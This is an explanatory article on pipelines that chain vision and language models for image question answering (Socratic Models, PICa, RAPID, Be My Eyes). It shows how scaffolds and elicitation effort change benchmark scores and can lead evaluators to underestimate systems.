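# Chaining language and vision models: how pipelines change benchmark scores, and the risk of underestimating AI systems

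## What a chained system is and what a benchmark score measures

A language model and a vision model can work on the same problem without being trained together, as long as the output of one becomes part of the input of the other. The vision model describes a photograph or chart in words, and the language model works out an answer from that description. Such a combination often scores differently on a test than either model does alone, sometimes by tens of points, and the difference is not always an improvement. This makes a single model's score harder to interpret than it looks.

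### Models, prompts and pipelines

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing to predict what comes next, and it then continues whatever text it receives. That text, called the prompt, contains the question and any instructions, examples or documents that the user or another program has added. Many current models also accept pictures, but "language model" here means a model that gets only text, unless noted otherwise. The term describes a model's role in a chain, and the same model can fill both the language and vision roles.

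A vision-language model (VLM) handles images and text together. *How Vision-Language Tasks Benefit from Large Pre-trained Models* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Discriminative models, such as CLIP, score how well a text fits an image. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers u and the text into a list v of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). CLIP can rank the captions "a dog on a beach" and "a cat on a sofa" by how well they fit a photograph, but it cannot write a caption. Generative models, such as BLIP and LLaVA, take an image and a question and write an answer. LLaVA converts the image's visual features into the same numerical form as the words of a prompt, so its language model can process the image and question as one sequence.

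A pipeline is a sequence of calls to one or more models in which the output of one call enters the prompt of the next. The sequence can be fixed in advance, or a model can select each call as the pipeline runs. The survey by Qi and colleagues covers several designs. A language model can generate sentences for CLIP to score against the image. A generative VLM can turn the image into text for a language model. CLIP can also supply that text by ranking ready-made lists. Socratic Models (2022) used it to rank places and objects by how well they fitted the image, then put the best matches in the language model's prompt. A language model can also split a hard question into easier ones, or write a plan, in plain words or program code, that calls other models. In any of these designs, the perceiver is the model or call that describes what is in the image, and the reasoner is the one that works out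 the answer from that description.

The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, loops, memory and stopping rules. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as "the prompts, tools, and control logic". Some writers call it a "harness". A pipeline is a scaffold, and a bare prompt is a minimal one.

### One chart question, answered two ways

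Chartography is a benchmark of professional charts from the company Surge AI. One of its sample questions uses a paediatric growth chart, whose curves show height by age at different percentiles. The task is to find the 50th-percentile height for a four-year-old girl to the nearest half centimetre. The intended answer is 100.5 cm, and the grader accepts anything from 100 to 101 cm.

In a single call, a VLM receives the chart and the question and writes its answer. It has to find the right curve, find age four, read off the height and round it, all in one response. If it answers 103, it gets no credit, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong. The single-prompt baseline is the score a model gets with one such call per question and no tools. The model may still write out its reasoning before it answers.

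A chain might consist of a planning call, a looking call and an answering call. In the planning call, a language model receives the question without the chart and writes a request to find the curve for the 50th percentile, follow it to age four, and report the nearest height markings above and below. In the looking call, a VLM receives the chart and the request, and reports that the curve passes about halfway between 100 and 101. In the answering call, the language model receives the original question and the report, and returns 100.5. The models exchange only text.

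The request limits the perceiver to one spot on the chart, and the report leaves a record that a person can check. But the reasoner can't see the image. If the looking call wrongly returns 103, the answering call will most likely return 103 too, even if its reasoning is sound. Surge AI lists this error among the common ones for current models. They follow the correct percentile curve but misread where it crosses.

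Other errors have little to do with perception. One Chartography task is to find the size of a stone apron below an outlet pipe, for a flow smaller than any plotted on the chart for that pipe. Engineers conventionally use the lowest plotted value in this case, but most of the models extrapolated beyond the curve. A more accurate perceiver would not have helped, because the models lacked this convention.

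Researchers can separate these cases in two ways. The first is to replace the perceiver with an oracle description, a correct account of the image written by a person or taken from the underlying data. If the reasoner still fails, perception was not the only problem. The second is to run a text-only control, the same test with the image removed, to see how much of it can be answered from the text alone. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 29.2% of the visual mathematics problems in MathVista without the images.

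### The benchmarks that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Eight of them, or families of them, come up repeatedly in work on chained systems:

- *MMMU* (2023), by Yue, Ni and colleagues, contains about 11,500 college-level questions with images, in 30 subjects from art to engineering.
- *MMMU-Pro* (2024), by Yue, Zheng and colleagues, is a harder version that drops questions language models could answer without the image, offers up to ten options instead of four, and also presents each question inside a screenshot or photograph.
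- *MathVista* (2023), by Lu, Bansal and colleagues, combines 28 existing datasets and three new ones into 6,141 mathematical problems about diagrams, charts and photographs.
- MathVision consists of competition-level mathematics problems with figures, in 16 disciplines and at five levels of difficulty, according to *H-OPD* (2026), a paper on training multimodal models.
- ARC-style grid puzzles, named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, show a few small coloured grids before and after an unstated transformation, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid.
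- CharXiv, which Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built from 2,323 charts in scientific papers, has descriptive questions about a chart's basic elements and reasoning questions that combine several of them.
- Chartography has questions by professionals who read such charts for a living; the best model in Surge AI's published results, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 45%, while frontier models score around 90% on CharXiv.
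- *GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, contains 466 questions for general assistants, which typically call for web browsing, other tools or attached files such as images, and have one short answer each.

### What a score belongs to

People usually quote a benchmark score as a property of a model. It is better to write it as A(M, s, T), where M is the model or set of models, s is the scaffold, and T is the set of tasks together with its grading rule. If T has n tasks, and gᵢ is the credit that the rule gives to the answer on task i (usually 1 or 0), then

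A(M, s, T) = (1/n) × the sum over all tasks of the expected value of gᵢ.

The word "expected" is needed because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Evaluators estimate A from a few runs per task, often only one.

All three arguments affect the score. When Yue and colleagues changed T in their MMMU-Pro tests by raising the number of options per question from the usual four or so to about ten, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Part of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since the score from random choice falls from 24.9% to 12.8%. The grading rule can change the score as much. On the growth chart, a flat tolerance of 5% would accept anything from about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, so the misreading of 103 cm would count as correct.

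Changing s can move the score even more. Kapoor and colleagues ran GAIA under two scaffolds: their own generalist scaffold, which includes a tool for querying a VLM, and Open Deep Research, from the company Hugging Face. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on its high reasoning setting, scored 64.2% with the generalist scaffold and 35.8% with Open Deep Research. Claude Opus 4, without that setting, scored 30.3% with the generalist scaffold and 57.6% with Open Deep Research. Each figure is the best run for that model and scaffold, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, no fixed correction for the scaffold could fit both models, because each did better with a different one.

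The effect is not always this large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's coding tool. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models through 642 tasks under three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected how many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

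Changing the scaffold may affect the ranking of models less than their scores, though the evidence is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which the order of the models stayed stable while absolute scores became harder to predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking and found coefficients from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, to 0.15 on a web navigation benchmark. Even a stable ranking gives little support to a claim that a model cannot do something, because every model in the ranking could be scoring too low.

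"Capability" can therefore mean what one model can do or what a particular arrangement of models and tools can do. To measure a single model's capability, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing the model under several scaffolds, without crediting it with advantages that come from any one of them. In a test of a composed system, the scaffold is part of what is being tested. For example, a language model that receives no image cannot read a growth chart, but it may be able to when paired with a VLM, in which case the ability belongs to the pair.

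In practice the two are hard to separate, because a scaffold also influences how a model goes about a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how Claude Opus 4.6 got its answers on CORE-Bench, where the same result may appear both in a program's printed output and in a figure. The model got its answer by looking at a figure in 3% of cases under Claude Code and 31% under the benchmark's own scaffold, so the choice of scaffold changed how often the same tasks tested vision.

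### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get a model or system to show the best performance it is capable of on a task. Underelicitation is testing with too little of that effort, so that the score falls below what the model or system can do. To put a number on the shortfall, let s₀ be the single-prompt baseline and S(B) the set of all scaffolds that a budget B allows, in money, tokens or working time. The elicitation gap is

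G(M, T, B) = max over s in S(B) of A(M, s, T) − A(M, s₀, T).

The gap is never negative because the single prompt is one of the allowed scaffolds. Some pipelines still do worse than the single prompt. A larger budget can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. If a scaffold adds a second model, M must include that model too. The gain then belongs to the pair, and it would be a mistake to read it as hidden ability in either one.

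Evaluators try only a handful of scaffolds, so the best score they find is a lower bound on the maximum achievable within the budget. This is why methods for estimating the gap between the baseline and that maximum matter. Even the lower bound can be too high if evaluators try many scaffolds on the same few tasks and keep the luckiest. The gap also depends on the choice of baseline. On MMMU-Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when prompted to answer directly and 55.0% when prompted to reason step by step. Both are single prompts, so a gap is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which one is the baseline.

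In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use a similar term, "publication elicitation gap", for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems readers take it to be about. They argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited those capabilities, and this applies here too. They estimate that about 52.5% of the abstracts they audited stated their conclusions about "AI" in general.

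### When a low score is evidence

A low score has many possible causes. The scaffold may have broken. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The model may also have run out of its token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens, and scores rose substantially on several benchmarks. They caution that when extra computation does not help, the model may have reached a real limit, or the protocol may not have provided some other kind of help that it needed.

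In Chartography, Surge AI found that longer reasoning often preserved a misread value instead of correcting it, so more tokens alone don't reliably fix these errors. A model that places a peak two gridlines too low may be unable to read such a chart at all, or it may read the peak correctly once it can enlarge that part of the image or another model prompts it about that one point. The single-prompt score is the same in either case, so it can't show whether the ability is absent.

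## Describing the image in words for a language model

The simplest pipeline runs in one direction. A perceiver describes the image, and a reasoner works from the description alone. If the description omits a detail, the reasoner has to guess it or answer without it. Researchers first used this design because the large language models of 2021 took only text. It is still an easy way to attach a newer reasoner to an older VLM.

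### Socratic Models

*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) generalized the approach by treating a system as a graph. Each node is a module, either a pretrained model or an outside service such as web search, and each edge is a piece of language passed from one module to the next. No module needs further training, because the designers write prompt templates that carry the text between them. One example uses six calls to three models to label what a person is doing in a first-person video. A VLM lists visible things, a language model suggests sounds that might go with them, and an audio model picks the sound that best fits the recording. The language model then proposes activities, the VLM ranks these against the video, and the language model writes a summary.

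Image captioning takes a shorter path through the graph:

caption = VLM₃(LM₂(VLM₁(image)))

The subscripts number the steps. In step 1, CLIP ranks the entries in ready-made lists, as described earlier. Besides places and objects, the lists cover image types (photo, cartoon, sketch or painting) and the number of people. The best matches fill the blanks in a template, which ends by asking for a short caption. In step 2, OpenAI's GPT-3 completes this prompt 20 times, with enough randomness that the captions differ. In step 3, CLIP scores all 20 captions against the image, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

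The third step is useful because GPT-3 writes captions without access to the image and may invent details. Re-ranking can discard a caption that fits the image badly, but it can't add a detail missing from all 20 candidates. The lists in step 1 also limit what the system can detect. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the system often misses the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or where objects are relative to each other.

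They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image. CIDEr breaks each caption into runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n it turns a caption c into a list of numbers gₙ(c), with one number per run. The number is higher if the run is frequent in this caption and lower if it is common across the dataset, so "cherry tree" counts for more than "in front". With m human captions s₁ to sₘ for the image,

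CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) × the sum over j of gₙ(c)·gₙ(sⱼ) / (|gₙ(c)||gₙ(sⱼ)|),

and CIDEr is the average over the four values of n. Papers usually multiply the result by a constant, so it can exceed 100 and is not a percentage.

The main test used 100 random images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions. ZeroCap, the best earlier method not trained on the task, scored 18.0. The chain scored 44.5, and 76.3 when its prompt included three captions from the COCO training set. ClipCap, a model trained on that whole set, scored 152.4.

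These differences partly reflect style. The three examples did not improve the VLM's detections, so most of the increase from 44.5 to 76.3 probably came from GPT-3 writing more like a COCO annotator. For one photograph, ClipCap produced "A wooden table sitting in front of a window", while the chain produced "This image shows an inviting dining space with plenty of natural light". Both may be accurate, but the first is much closer to the usual wording of COCO captions.

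A second test used *Concadia* (2021), a dataset that pairs images with text from the articles around them. It separates descriptions, which are meant to replace an image ("a portrait of a man with a beard in a suit"), from captions, which connect it to the article ("a photo of Abraham Lincoln"). The chain had a CIDEr score of 38.9 on captions, compared with 11.3 for a model trained on the dataset. On descriptions, the scores were 22.6 and 17.4. When Zeng and colleagues added the human-written description to the prompt, the caption score rose to 93.8. They treat this score as a rough upper bound for a chain that perceives images accurately, although some of the rise may come from wording that the description and the caption share. The language model did about as well as the chain when given only the article text, which suggests that its output was partly guesswork based on that text.

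The third test was video retrieval, in which the system must find the right caption for a video. The earlier method compared CLIP's representations of the video frames and the captions. Zeng and colleagues added a speech transcript, had GPT-3 summarise it, and multiplied CLIP's score for each caption by the similarity between that caption and the summary. The share of videos with the correct caption ranked first rose from 40.3% to 44.7% (their introduction gives the starting figure as 40.7%). Among the videos with long transcripts, which made up a third of the total, it rose from 41.5% to 54.9%. The chain did better because it used the soundtrack, which the earlier method ignored, so the result is not evidence that putting images into words helps.

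### Answering questions from captions

Most benchmarks consist of questions about images rather than requests for captions. *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) had already described PICa, a chain for visual question answering (VQA). PICa prompts GPT-3 with an instruction, up to 16 worked examples, a machine-written caption and a question, in that order. In one case the caption describes people with umbrellas in a car park as it snows, and the question is about the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. GPT-3 answers "32 degrees". The full version also gives GPT-3 a list of object tags, chooses worked examples that resemble the new question and image, and keeps the most probable answer from five different prompts.

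On OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge from outside the image, PICa scored 48.0%. The best earlier model, which had trained on the full OK-VQA training set, scored 39.4%. Yang and colleagues also varied the image description they gave GPT-3. With no description, it scored 30.1%, more than half of PICa's 48.0%. It scored 46.9% with a machine caption, 48.7% with one human caption and 53.3% with five.

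PICa did worse on VQAv2, where many questions are about visible details. It scored 56.1%, against 73.8% for Oscar, a model that trained on the task and worked from image features. Replacing the machine captions with five human ones raised PICa's score only to 59.7%. In the dataset's human baseline, people scored 40.8% from the question alone, 57.5% with captions and 83.3% with the image. Since people can reason about everyday scenes, the 26-point difference between captions and images mostly reflects what the captions left out. When a detail was missing, GPT-3 guessed a likely answer. It correctly said that a bedroom's walls were white, but answered "black" for a snowboarder's red jacket that the caption hadn't mentioned.

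Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, tried to reduce these omissions by using the question to guide the captions. In one example, the photograph shows a cat on a bed in front of a laptop, and the question is what pattern the comforter has. Captions written without the question mention the cat, the bed and the laptop, and the text model answers "houndstooth". Captions guided by the question mention a plaid blanket and a plaid comforter, and the model correctly answers "plaid". The first captions aren't wrong, but a photograph contains far more facts than a caption can hold, and without the question there was little reason to include the pattern of the bedding.

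To find the relevant parts of an image, the system uses BLIP, a VLM that can both score how well a text fits an image and write captions. BLIP divides the image into patches. As it compares the image with the question, each word of the question gives each patch a certain amount of attention, a weight for how much that patch influences the word's representation. The system calculates the relevance of patch i as

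rel(i) = (1/H) × the sum over words j and heads h of max(0, ∂sim/∂Aⱼᵢ⁽ʰ⁾) × Aⱼᵢ⁽ʰ⁾,

where Aⱼᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention from word j to patch i in head h (one of H parallel attention calculations), and sim is the match score between image and question. A patch counts as relevant if it receives attention and more attention to it would raise the match score. The system then samples 20 patches, favouring the relevant ones, and captions only those. It repeats this to produce 100 captions. Finally UnifiedQAv2, a question-answering model trained only on text, reads them and answers.

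Tiong and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on VQAv2:

| Text the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No captions | 33.4% |
| 5 captions of the whole image | 53.5% |
| 5 captions guided by the question | 56.3% |
| 5 human captions | 56.9% |
| 100 captions of the whole image | 58.6% |
| 100 captions guided by the question | 62.1% |

Guidance added about three points, and using 100 captions instead of five added between five and six. With a larger version of UnifiedQAv2, the chain scored 64.8% on another part of the dataset, compared with 56.3% for Flamingo, a much larger VLM trained on images and text together. On OK-VQA, however, Flamingo scored 50.6% and the chain 35.9%.

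The choice of answering model made an even bigger difference. When Tiong and colleagues replaced UnifiedQAv2 with GPT-J, a general language model, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 62.1% to 28.7%, lower than UnifiedQAv2 scored without any captions. A low score from a chain therefore doesn't show that the description was poor.

### Why a description cannot add information

Some of these chains beat models that had direct access to the image, even though they threw most of the image away before answering. An argument from information theory shows that the description itself can't be the source of such a gain. Let X be the image, Q the question, Y the correct answer and D the description, which the perceiver writes from X and Q without knowing Y. Then

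I(Y; D | Q) ≤ I(Y; X | Q).

Here I(Y; X | Q) is the mutual information between answer and image given the question, or how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. The inequality is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else.

The same is true of accuracy. Let A\*(X) be the accuracy of a perfect reasoner that has the image, and A\*(D) its accuracy with only the description. A reasoner with the image could always write the description itself and answer from that, so A\*(D) can't be higher than A\*(X). At best, the description preserves everything relevant to the answer and the two accuracies are equal.

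The argument assumes that the description draws only on the image and the question. The speech transcripts in the video test violated this assumption by adding another source of information. A human description can also violate it, for example if the writer knows who is in the picture. General knowledge stored in the perceiver does not violate it, because a perfect reasoner would already have that knowledge.

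Real models are far from perfect, which leaves room for a chain to help. If A_V is the accuracy of a VLM on its own and A_C the accuracy of the chain, then

A_C − A_V = [A\*(X) − A_V] − [A\*(X) − A\*(D)] − [A\*(D) − A_C].

The first bracket is the VLM's shortfall when it has the image. The second is the accuracy lost by replacing the image with a description, and the third is the language model's shortfall when it has the description. The chain scores higher than the VLM if the first term is larger than the other two combined. This is most likely when a question needs only a few visual facts but a lot of reasoning. When a question needs fine visual detail and hardly any reasoning, the description can lose a lot of accuracy, and better reasoning can recover little of it.

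### What a stronger reasoner adds

*Perceptual Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning via Reward-Optimized Captioning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RAPID, a system designed for the first situation. VLMs often contain an older language model, and replacing it normally requires expensive retraining on images and text. RAPID keeps the VLM for perception and passes its output to a newer text-only model, the reasoner. In the main experiments, the VLM is Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the reasoner is Qwen3-8B. The VLM receives the image and the question, and writes a description and a tentative answer with its reasoning. The reasoner receives the question and both texts, and is instructed to keep the tentative answer unless there is enough evidence that it is wrong.

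| Benchmark | VLM alone | Chain, no extra training | Chain with trained VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 70.3 | 70.0 | 76.1 |
| MathVision | 25.8 | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| MathVerse | 41.0 | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU | 57.3 | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| WeMath | 34.4 | 39.1 | 45.4 |
| DynaMath | 19.4 | 26.3 | 32.7 |
| LogicVista | 46.1 | 49.7 | 57.7 |
| Average | 42.0 | 47.5 | 53.2 |

Without any extra training, the chain raised the average from 42.0% to 47.5%. The largest gain by far was on MathVision's competition problems, while MathVista scores did not improve. Gou and colleagues found the same pattern with three other VLMs. Adding Qwen3-8B raised their MathVision scores by 13 to 14 points and lowered their MathVista scores by one to two. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoner, all the MathVista scores stayed below those of the VLMs alone.

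Perception errors are a plausible reason. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributed 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to misperception, such as misjudging a curve or misreading a plot. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify the errors of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on three sets of visual mathematics problems. Claude attributed 86.9% of them to perception. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and datasets, but both suggest that a stronger text-only reasoner would leave many errors uncorrected.

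Gou and colleagues also tested what the VLM should pass on. Before training, a tentative answer worked better with a plain description than with one written for the question. This looks inconsistent with the Plug-and-Play VQA result, but the two systems use the question differently. Plug-and-Play VQA used it to choose parts of the image, whereas RAPID includes it in the VLM's prompt and relies on the VLM to pick out what matters. An untrained VLM can do this badly. For example, one question was how much fuel a certain car would use in a year of motorway driving, based on a bar chart of miles per gallon with a table below it. Given this question, a smaller version of the VLM listed every car's top speed and price but none of the fuel figures. After training, it listed the fuel figures for all five cars.

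The training rewards descriptions that lead to correct answers. The VLM writes several descriptions of the same image, and a text-only model tries to answer the question from each. A description earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm then calculates

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the reward for description i, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Descriptions with a positive Âᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Âᵢ less likely. This caption training came after a stage that rewarded the VLM for correct answers of its own. After both, question-specific descriptions did better than plain ones, at 53.2% against 51.1%.

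This kind of training also rewards a VLM that solves the problem and writes out the solution instead of describing the image. Gou and colleagues saw this happen and added a penalty for outputs that contained no real caption. They still allowed captions to include the answer, because a good description of a clock may well state the time. RAPID also gives the reasoner the VLM's tentative answer, so the reasoner can fall back on the VLM's own attempt. The chain's score therefore can't be read as a measure of how well a description can replace an image.

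The untrained VLM's 42.0% isn't the right baseline for the trained system's 53.2%, because training raises the VLM's score to 45.9% after the first stage even without the chain. When the trained VLM did both jobs, with the image still available in the second step, the two-step process raised its score only from 44.7% to 46.1%, so most of the gain must come from using a better reasoner. The 53.2% may be slightly high, because Gou and colleagues chose which stage of training to use by its average score on the same seven benchmarks. This doesn't affect the improvement from 42.0% to 47.5%, which involved no training.

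The most informative comparison is with VLMs trained around the same Qwen3-8B language model. Keye-VL-8B averaged 58.6% and InternVL3.5-8B 60.3%, both above the chain. Their vision components and training data also differ, so the gap does not reflect only what the text description loses. Still, the result fits the information argument, since a chain has less to make up for once the newer language model can use the image directly. RAPID's advantage is that it needs far less training computation. Gou and colleagues estimate that the two VLMs needed roughly a thousand times as much.

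The MathVision result matters most for interpreting the original scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.8% on its own, while the chain reached 40.4% with Qwen3-8B relying on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions of the figures. The VLM may have been extracting useful information that it couldn't reason with, so its low score may not mean that it can't read figures in competition problems. A text-only control would show how much of the 40.4% Qwen3-8B could have reached from the questions alone.

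### How much of an image a caption can hold

Tu and colleagues tested captions as substitutes for images more directly. They used Qwen2.5-VL models to caption the images in ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 visual reasoning questions with checkable answers. A text-only reasoner, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, then received each question and caption, without a tentative answer. It answered 66.1% of the questions correctly with captions from the 3-billion-parameter model, 70.4% with captions from the 7-billion model, 75.1% with the 32-billion model and 75.3% with the 72-billion model.

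Tu and colleagues conclude that good captions can provide enough information for reasoning. Because the reasoner stayed the same throughout, the nine-point rise shows that caption quality matters. But they don't report scores for the reasoner without captions or for a model given the images. If the reasoner could already answer half of the questions from the text alone, 75% would be much less impressive. Elsewhere in the paper, the captioner also receives the question. If it did here too, some captions may contain partial or complete solutions. Scores barely rose when the captioner grew from 32 to 72 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger model's captions were hardly any better or because the remaining errors were the reasoner's.

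In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems. They collected 657 images of everyday scenes, documents, shopping pages and scenes relevant to robots, with about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. They removed questions that a language model could answer without the image. Each VLM then wrote one caption per image without seeing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B answered all the questions from that caption. It could also choose "cannot answer", which scored slightly more than the expected score of a random guess, so a caption did better if it omitted a detail than if it got the detail wrong.

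GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it had the image. The score fell by about nine points when Qwen2.5-72B answered from GPT-5's captions, and the loss for the other models in this comparison ranged from about 11 to 32 points. The chain has almost nothing to gain on these questions, because a VLM with the image makes few mistakes. Some of the loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading adequate captions rather than from information missing from them.

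The loss depended heavily on the type of image. For GPT-5 it was about 5 points on shopping pages, 7 on documents, 11 on everyday scenes and 14 on the robot scenes. Shopping pages contain a lot of text, which is easy to copy into a caption. The positions of objects and the state of a task are harder to describe, and Yang and colleagues found that captions of the robot scenes often lacked them.

A VLM's accuracy with images was also a poor guide to how useful its captions were to a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much weaker open model, were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images themselves, but 17.2 points apart when a language model answered from their captions.

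Increasing the average caption length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points, but increasing it from 317 to 471 added less than half a point. Yang and colleagues also tried listing the kinds of information that a caption should cover, such as object colours or table structure, but this usually made the captions worse. GPT-5 scored 90.3% with the plain instruction to describe the image in detail, and 83.2% with the list. Its score on documents fell from 90.8% to 72.4%. In one example, it wrote only a few words under each heading in the list, where a plain prompt had produced a fuller description. A chain with several turns can recover the missing details through follow-up questions, but one that sends only a single description cannot.

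## Letting the language model question the vision model

In a two-way chain, the perceiver describes the image and the reasoner starts on the problem. If the description left out a detail the reasoner needs, the reasoner asks about it, and the perceiver looks at the image again before replying. The loop ends when a model reports enough confidence or the chain reaches a limit on turns.

The limit that the image sets on a single description applies to a whole dialogue too. If D₁ to Dₖ are the perceiver's successive reports, then

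I(Y; D₁, …, Dₖ | Q) = the sum over j of I(Y; Dⱼ | Q, D₁, …, Dⱼ₋₁) ≤ I(Y; X | Q).

No term in the sum is negative, so a perfect reasoner never does worse with another report, but a real one can, because it may rely on a false report or abandon a correct answer.

### Be My Eyes

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a small VLM, the perceiver, and a large language model, the reasoner, exchange messages for up to five turns. At the start, only the perceiver has the problem, including its text. The reasoner usually begins by asking for the question and the relevant visual details. Once the perceiver has sent these, the reasoner works on the problem and asks for clarification where needed. The loop does not use confidence to decide when to stop. When the turns run out, the perceiver writes the final answer based on the conversation. It can therefore check the reasoner's conclusion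 against the image, but it can also overrule a correct one.

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the perceiver and test two reasoners. One is DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model with strong reasoning. The other is GPT-4o without access to the image, a setup Huang and colleagues call GPT-4.

The small VLM sometimes strayed from its role or overlooked details, so Huang and colleagues trained it on simulated conversations. GPT-4o wrote questions about computer-generated charts and diagrams, then played both perceiver and reasoner, with up to eight attempts per question. Huang and colleagues kept a conversation if it led to the answer GPT-4o gave when shown the image, and discarded questions GPT-4o could answer without the image, which left 12,145 questions. The chain therefore relied on training as well as prompts, and its perceiver learned from GPT-4o, the same model Huang and colleagues then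 compared the chain with.

| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no image | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with image | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o, with image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4 and perceiver | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and perceiver | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

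On MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.0% with the images and DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.8% without them. Together they scored 67.4%, almost level with GPT-4o's 68.3%. The gain was larger on the medical questions in MMMU-Pro, where the vision model was Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lingshu-7B scored 35.0% alone, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.0% without the images, and the pair scored 58.7%, against 59.1% for GPT-4o. Testing DeepSeek-R1 only by itself would have badly underestimated what it could do with a small open vision model attached.

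On MathVision, the pair scored 48.5% and GPT-4o scored 36.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6% without seeing the figures, so the perceiver accounts for only about half of the pair's 12-point lead.

#### What the dialogue adds

Huang and colleagues tested parts of the system separately on MMMU, using GPT-4 as the reasoner. The perceiver alone scored 54.0% before training and 54.6% after. Pairing GPT-4 with the untrained perceiver gave 62.7%. With the trained perceiver limited to a single report, the pair scored 64.0%, and the full system scored 64.6%.

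So 8.7 of the 10.6 points gained over the untrained VLM required no training. Training the perceiver added 1.9 points, and allowing more than one turn added 0.6. On the other three benchmarks, several turns beat one by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues call multi-turn communication crucial, which seems too strong for differences of this size. For comparison, vLLM's *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct*, a page of test results from the makers of a program for running models, lists a standard error of 1.6 points for a single MMMU score. Several turns did score higher than one on all four benchmarks, so the dialogue may well help a little. But the single-turn version also had slightly different prompts and let the reasoner give the final answer, so the number of turns was not the only difference.

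Almost all of the improvement on MMMU therefore came from giving the perceiver's report to a stronger reasoner, which a one-way chain also does. On MathVista, however, the stronger reasoner added almost nothing. GPT-4 with the untrained perceiver scored 65.1%, the same as that perceiver alone, and the full system scored 68.3%, compared with 67.7% for the trained perceiver alone. RAPID, the one-way chain from the previous section, also gained nothing on MathVista before training.

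One of the published conversations concerns a botanical drawing of a plant with long, narrow leaves. Alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified the plant as a grass. In the chain, it described the same leaves but added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. Sedges often grow in wet places, so this description was enough for GPT-4 to correctly choose the sedge family without asking a follow-up question.

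#### Borrowed eyes compared with a model's own

In these tests, GPT-4o scored higher with its own vision than with a separate perceiver on three of the four benchmarks: 68.3% against 64.6% on MMMU, 56.7% against 49.9% on MMMU-Pro, and 36.4% against 32.8% on MathVision. On MathVista, it scored 2.7 points higher with the separate perceiver. A model that can already use images usually scores lower when it has to rely on another model's descriptions of them.

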